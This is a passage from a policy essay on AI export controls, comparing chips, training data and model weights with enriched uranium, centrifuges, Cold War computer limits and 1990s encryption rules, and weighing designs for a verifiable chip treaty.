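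If China's AI progress slows in 2027, the cause could be BIS's restrictions on renting chips or American companies' efforts to stop distillation, since both are happening at once. Supporters of the controls can also explain any result, calling a wide gap between American and Chinese AI a success and a narrow one a reason for stricter enforcement. To guard against this, they could say in advance how narrow a gap, by what date, would convince them that the policy had failed. Critics who expect China to catch up should likewise say how wide a gap, by what date, would convince them that they were wrong.

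### Data controls

Researchers have measured far less about data controls than about chip controls. The Justice Department's rule on personal data has applied since April 2025, but counting blocked sales would not show whether Chinese intelligence services know less about Americans. Lohn lists many other ways China gets data, including hacking, intercepting telecommunications traffic, and collecting it through cars and drones. A ban on sales also does not affect data that Chinese hackers had already stolen, including US government personnel records and the credit bureau Equifax's data on about half of all Americans.

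Investigators could cheaply test part of the rule by repeating what *WIRED*'s reporters did at Büchel Air Base. Posing as a Chinese company, they could ask a sample of American data brokers for phone locations near military bases and record how many refused. A second round a year later would show whether compliance was improving, though not whether a real intelligence service had found another source.

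To judge controls on scientific and commercial training data, researchers would need to know how much a dataset improves a model and how long a rival would take to replace it. Developers measured the first when they left viruses out of the training data for biological models, but only for one narrow field and only on computer tests. Battery measurements and simulated workplaces have no equivalent of Epoch's chip counts. Even a basic inventory of which datasets cross the border and who buys them would help.

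## Judging whether the comparison with nuclear weapons is apt

Dario Amodei compared chip sales to nuclear sales twice within a week in January 2026. As the US government moved to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, he told an interviewer in Davos that this was crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He used the comparison again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Fortune (2026) dates to 26 January, to answer supporters who say the sales spread the American "tech stack", the chips and software on which other companies build. Amodei wrote that this was like arming North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

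Amodei has a point about profits, since a large market share doesn't make up for selling a customer something very dangerous. But in the Boeing remark he assumes the chips are dangerous, and he argues for that separately. He calls chips and chipmaking tools the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI and says China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. He expects the critical period for building a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to fall within those years. He fears that an authoritarian government with such a system could make its rule unshakeable at home, or find and strike another country's nuclear submarines.

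Jensen Huang ran Nvidia until he resigned on 12 November 2026, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the Boeing remark to him and suggested that computing power was like enriched uranium. Huang called the comparison with nuclear weapons "lunacy" and the one with uranium "a lousy analogy". He said that China can make its own chips and that Patel's logic would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory and electricity. Tom's Hardware reports that he also called the comparison with atomic bombs stupid in a lecture at Stanford.

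Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia wants Chinese customers. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys a lot of computing power, which would probably cost more if those developers could bid for the same chips. Axios (2026) reported in July that Huang thought some companies, which he did not name, wanted regulations "to their advantage". Nvidia supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is also a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, so Amodei was attacking the sales of one of his own backers. These interests are a good reason to check what each man says about Chinese factories or the pace of AI, but we can't tell from them who is right.

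The two men were also arguing about different claims. Amodei was talking mainly about what a hostile government could do with powerful AI, while Huang was talking mainly about the chip as a commercial product with substitutes. Neither said much about whether the controls governments use for nuclear goods would work for chips. Someone could agree with Amodei about the stakes and still think a chip is nothing like a warhead, or accept that chips resemble uranium and still expect inspections of data centres to fail.

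### The case for treating chips like uranium

Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons is hard to defend literally, because H200 chips are not explosives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a more careful comparison, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". A bomb programme needs fissile material, which is hard to make and possible to count, so governments control the material because they cannot control knowledge of the physics. An AI programme needs data, algorithms and computing power, and only computing power depends on scarce physical objects. The paper adds that computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. It cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used in training and a model's scores on standard tests.

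Sastry and colleagues consider the uranium analogy imperfect but encouraging. They also borrow the idea of breakout time, which is how long a state that broke its commitments would need to build a banned weapon or AI model. For a bomb, breakout time depends partly on how many centrifuges the state has, and for a large AI model it depends on how many chips it has. A training run that would take at least 39 days on 30,000 H100s would take more than a year on 3,000, which would give other governments time to notice and respond.

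The correlation is weaker support than it looks because it comes from models that differ enormously in scale. It confirms that a model trained with a million times more computing power will be better, which hardly anyone disputes. It is much less useful for comparing two models whose training differed by a factor of three, and export controls may well produce differences of about that size. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that computing thresholds track capability poorly, because developers have matched large models with far less computing power. They think controls should start with training data, which they consider the distinctive part of an AI system because the hardware and software are familiar. They worry most about personal data that could help an army choose targets. The success of Chinese developers with fewer chips supports their criticism of thresholds,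 but data is much harder to control than hardware.

Unlike Amodei, Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the United States and China to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They hope China will guard its own chips too, and recall that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. They support stopping chip smuggling to China, but they also see China as a partner in keeping chips from rogue actors.

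The case against selling chips to China can be made without comparing them to nuclear weapons. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (Jenkins, 2026) draws on arms control more broadly, which Jenkins oversaw as an under secretary of state in the Biden administration. Companies constantly complained to her that the rules on military equipment cost them sales. The government loosened those rules where it could but still had to weigh sales against national security, and Jenkins wants it to treat chips the same way. She adds that export controls work best when other supplier countries adopt similar ones, and that those countries will want to know whether the United States puts money or security first.

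Her argument depends only on the claim that advanced chips would add appreciably to China's military power. It also leads more directly to a refusal, because the United States has embargoed arms sales to China since 1989 but has an agreement to trade nuclear goods with it. Jenkins goes too far in saying that officials "simply ignored" the existing regulations, because BIS rewrote its rule in January 2026 and licensed sales under the new one.

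### Uranium, chips, data and weights

Whether the objects are alike depends on which object and which property. The table compares highly enriched uranium with the three kinds of export.

| Property | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Scientific and training data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a weapon | Short | Long | Usually long; shorter for some pathogen data | Short for some models |
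| Civilian use | Narrow | Very broad | Very broad | Very broad |
| Makers | A few states | A few designers, one dominant manufacturer | Thousands of laboratories and companies | A few at the frontier, more close behind |
| Copying | Impossible | Needs an advanced factory | Almost free | Almost free |
| Detection | Accounting, sampling, some radiation | Accounting; large data centres are visible | Very hard | Very hard |
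| Threshold quantity | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Depends on the use | No general figure | One copy |
| Ageing | Negligible | Years | Varies | Months or years |
| Substitutes | Plutonium | Other chips, better methods | Often a repeated experiment | Open or distilled models |
| Agreement among suppliers | 48 governments, including China | Partial, among the US and its allies | None | None |

A chip is several steps from doing harm, because someone must still gather data, train a model and use it against a target. Patel claimed only that computing power "enables a weapon of a kind", not that it was a nuclear weapon. His example was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. In that example, it is the trained model that could be used to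 attack a computer, so model weights are closer to a weapon than chips are, though an attacker needs some chips to run them.

A government can restrict the most advanced AI chips and leave phones and cars alone, since Belfield cites an estimate that these chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Huang overlooks how narrow this category is when he objects that the same logic would cover ordinary processors. But advanced AI chips have far wider civilian uses than highly enriched uranium. A country that cannot buy the uranium may have to redesign a few research reactors, whereas without good chips its hospitals, universities and software companies have less computing power.

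AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods because their production depends on fewer companies. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Huang said that China can make its own chips. North Korea can also make its own nuclear weapons, but that doesn't justify selling it more. A buyer's own production makes a sale harmless only if the sale adds little to what the buyer has. Patel asked Huang why Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips if Huawei's could replace them. Huang said that Nvidia's were better and easier to program, but that customers would take whatever was available if they had no better choice.

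Huang also argued that China's plentiful electricity makes up for weaker chips, since a developer can connect four or ten times as many. That works for chips China already has, but electricity cannot replace chips that Huawei has been unable to make for lack of memory. Huang is right more generally that chips have substitutes, since a developer with a better training method can get the same model from fewer chips. A skilled bomb designer can also reduce the amount of fissile material needed, but cannot eliminate it or keep halving it every year or so.

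Uranium is easier to detect at a border than chips are because it is radioactive, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as a limit of the analogy. But shielding can hide highly enriched uranium, and 25 kilograms takes up little more than a litre, which narrows the difference. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example, installed in eight-chip servers of 130 kilograms each, would weigh nearly 490 tonnes and draw almost 40 megawatts. A smuggler can move a few servers unnoticed, but a government would struggle to hide the whole data centre. It could much more easily hide what the data centre was doing. Enrichment plants scatter particles that inspectors can collect and analyse, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

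Chips have no equivalent of the critical mass needed for a nuclear weapon. Patel said that any extra computing power helps a developer, while Huang said China had long ago passed the amount needed for the abilities that worry Patel. They can both be right, because different uses need different amounts. Hackers may need one server to run a capable model, a weapons laboratory about 1,500 H200s for what BIS calls a supercomputer, and a leading developer tens of thousands for a large training run. Officials therefore have to decide which danger they want to prevent before they can set a threshold, whereas nuclear inspectors all start from the same danger.

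Chips age much faster than uranium, which gives their suppliers a power that uranium suppliers lack. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a state that has enough for a bomb can ignore its supplier. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them uncompetitive, so a supplier can put pressure on a buyer by withholding the next generation. However, Huang said in April that developers had trained most current models on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. A company that cannot buy new chips falls behind its competitors, but it can still train a dangerous model on its old ones.

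The politics among suppliers in the chip trade are almost the reverse of those in the nuclear trade. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and helps decide what its members should restrict, but it is the main target of the chip restrictions. The countries that impose those restrictions disagree about how far to go.

Governments can control highly enriched uranium so strictly because it is close to a weapon and nobody can copy it. Chips are also hard to copy, but they are far from a weapon. Model weights can be close to a weapon but are easy to copy, and most scientific data is easy to copy and far from a weapon. Nuclear-style accounting would therefore work best on chips, where the danger is least direct, and worst on weights. The nearest nuclear counterpart to controls on data is the secrecy of weapons designs. A set of 50,000 battery measurements has little in common with a bomb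 design, but data on how to make a virus spread faster has much more in common with one, which is one reason to control it separately.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and argues that the analogy is useful despite such differences. Writers use nuclear history to find terms for strategic problems, learn from failed policies and win attention for ambitious proposals, none of which requires close similarity. This is a fair defence of the research, although the review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, which favours people who find it useful. But a licensing officer who refuses a sale because chips are like uranium has to show that the two are alike in the respect that justifies refusing.

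### How soon powerful AI arrives

Amodei's argument depends on timing. Suppose China needs eight years to make advanced chips in large numbers. If AI that can decide a contest between states arrives in three years, refusing to sell chips to China now could determine which country has it first. If it arrives in fifteen years, American companies will have lost a market and China will have its own chips in time anyway.

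Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that controls should depend on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or reaching a plateau. If it is accelerating, they would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) bases its case on the same condition. It judged that progress had stalled and concluded that looser controls were probably right.

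That judgement did not last, as Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within two months. By June, American officials were restricting access to models because of what the models could do to computer systems. Anyone who accepts the condition should now be much less comfortable with loose controls. But rapid progress does not prove that superintelligence is close, and even without superintelligence, an army can use chips to sort intelligence reports or plan operations.

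The condition also leaves out whether refusing to sell would still make a difference. Huang thinks it is too late because China already has enough computing power. He called China's supply enormous, but also said the United States has a hundred times as much as anywhere else, which is far above the roughly seven-to-one ratio in Epoch's count of computing power added since 2022. The Brookings commentary gives better evidence for his side, reporting that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, a model with strong coding abilities, entirely on Chinese chips. Patel replied that the number of copies matters even after the first model exists, because a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand, and that American companies can repair their software if they reach each new ability first. His argument supports delaying China even if it could eventually build such a model.

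### Economic primacy

Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that American politicians use "national security" as a vague term for protecting an economic order that the United States dominates. He quotes a 2025 congressional report that says the government has tried since 2018 to sustain American leadership in chips and AI while slowing China's "development of competitive capabilities". He also quotes Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who called chip restrictions the best tool for outcompeting China.

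These statements show that officials want an economic lead, and several of them have said so openly. The military danger may still be real, because the same cluster can serve a company and an army, and Wilkins does not examine the military uses. His criticism weakens the nuclear comparison more than the case for a military danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members peaceful nuclear technology, and it was not meant to stop any country from growing richer through nuclear power. The treaty therefore does not support an effort to hold back China's whole AI industry.

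### Enrichment plants and supercomputers

Centrifuges are a better nuclear comparison for chips than uranium is. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium to 4.5 percent for power stations has already done about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent for a bomb, so its operator can get there mostly by running the same machines for longer. A cluster of chips can likewise train a medical model one month and a military one the next. Officials who approve either therefore have to worry about what it will be used for later.

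In this comparison, the weights correspond to enriched uranium. Most countries with nuclear power stations have no enrichment plant. They pay a company such as Urenco, which operates in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, to enrich uranium for them. Governments generally welcome this because the customer gets fuel without getting centrifuges, and inspectors can track the fuel afterwards. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia also gets the weights without getting the chips, but the weights are a file, and inspectors can't track its copies. Paying for enrichment therefore reduces the danger far more than renting chips does.

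Suppliers of centrifuges try to sell them as "black boxes", so that the buyer can run the machines without learning how to build them. An H200 chip is already close to a black box, since a company does not learn how to manufacture one by owning it. That is a reason to guard chipmaking machines even more closely than chips.

The Cold War controls on computers are an even closer comparison, since they also limited a commercial product by its processing speed and pushed at least one buyer to make its own. In 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but it offered a less powerful model than India wanted and restricted its use. The next year India set up a state centre to build its own supercomputer, and the centre completed its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

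In the 1990s engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into one powerful system, so a limit on each machine mattered less. The per-chip thresholds have the same weakness. The main difference is that many companies could make the ordinary processors, while very few factories make today's AI chips. Governments can enforce the present controls better than the old ones as long as production stays this concentrated.

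### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Encryption is the best precedent for weights, because it was also software that anyone could copy. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies did not want foreigners to have encryption the agencies could not break, so until 1996 the State Department kept most of it on the munitions list with missiles and tanks. The department generally let companies export ordinary commercial software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys.

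Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed permission. Officials told him Snuffle was a munition and he would need a licence to export it. He sued in 1995.

A federal judge in San Francisco ruled the next year that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge then held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. The Clinton administration had meanwhile moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's control list, but the judge ruled against the Commerce regulations too. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost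 unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The ruling never became a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Authors could now post source code online if they told the government where to find it, and companies could export most commercial encryption of any strength after a technical review. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

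The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. A George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere, so the controls were costing American companies sales. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption to protect their customers, and faster computers had made the permitted keys easy to break. In 1997 another Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with 250 workstations. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein's case, used a machine that cost under $250,000 to break a 56-bit key in less than three days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

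The weak versions did lasting damage to security at home. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules changed, researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use leftover export-grade keys.

Model weights resemble encryption software in that they spread easily and restricting them raises a free speech question, though a court might protect human-readable code more readily than a trillion unreadable numbers. But the danger is different, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread made most of them safer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments should let a technology spread if it favours defenders and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. By that test, the good outcome with encryption does not justify publishing a model that can help someone design a virus. The encryption controls are also a poor guide to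 controlling chips, which are physical goods and cannot be downloaded.

### What a chip treaty would need

To copy the nuclear system exactly, the United States would first need an agreement with each buyer's government. Under the terms for reactor fuel, Alibaba would need American consent to transfer its H200s. Those terms also cover material produced with the fuel, so Alibaba might also need consent to transfer any model it had trained with the chips.

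Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would do this through a treaty. It could begin with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies dominate the supply chain. They would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met standards set by a new International AI Agency. To qualify, a state would have to regulate its largest training runs, protect the resulting weights and keep track of its chips. In return it would get the chips and a share in the benefits of AI. "Chips for Peace", a proposal that Hatz describes, offers much the same exchange.

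Belfield thinks inspection could start with a registry, based at first on reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Random audits and unique identifiers for chips would follow, and eventually visits to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

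Counting AI chips is easier than checking how they have been used. A nuclear inspector who finds all the uranium in place has learned most of what matters, but chips that are all in place may still have been used to train a forbidden model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that inspectors may have to detect violations with only limited access to the code, hardware or models. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine the code on site and report only whether the operator had complied. Both governments would then have to trust the inspecting system, which would be difficult when each suspects the other's software.

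China is the largest obstacle. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly because the Soviet Union was a member. Hatz recounts an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that contrasts the treaty with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. A chip agreement without China would look more like CoCom. China could also supply everyone outside the agreement once Huawei had chips to spare.

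China would have to accept a lower status, too. The nuclear treaty recognises it as a nuclear power, while the kind of chip treaty Belfield proposes would treat it as a buyer that must qualify. Belfield answers that this would still be better for China than the 2024 controls, which offered it no way to earn access to advanced chips. That incentive has weakened since January 2026, because BIS has been willing to license H200s for China without such a treaty. The United States could restore it by offering its newest chips in exchange for inspections, but supporters of controls least want to sell those chips.

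Another model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also discusses. The United States and China both belong to it, it applies the same prohibition to every member, and its inspectors visit commercial factories that make ingredients for weapons. An AI treaty based on it would avoid the division between privileged and ordinary members that many countries resent in the nuclear treaty. However, the convention's members agreed to give up a whole class of weapon, and no major power proposes to give up AI, so an AI treaty would have to list particular uses to forbid. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty could forbid AI control of that decision, but counting chips would not help anyone check compliance.
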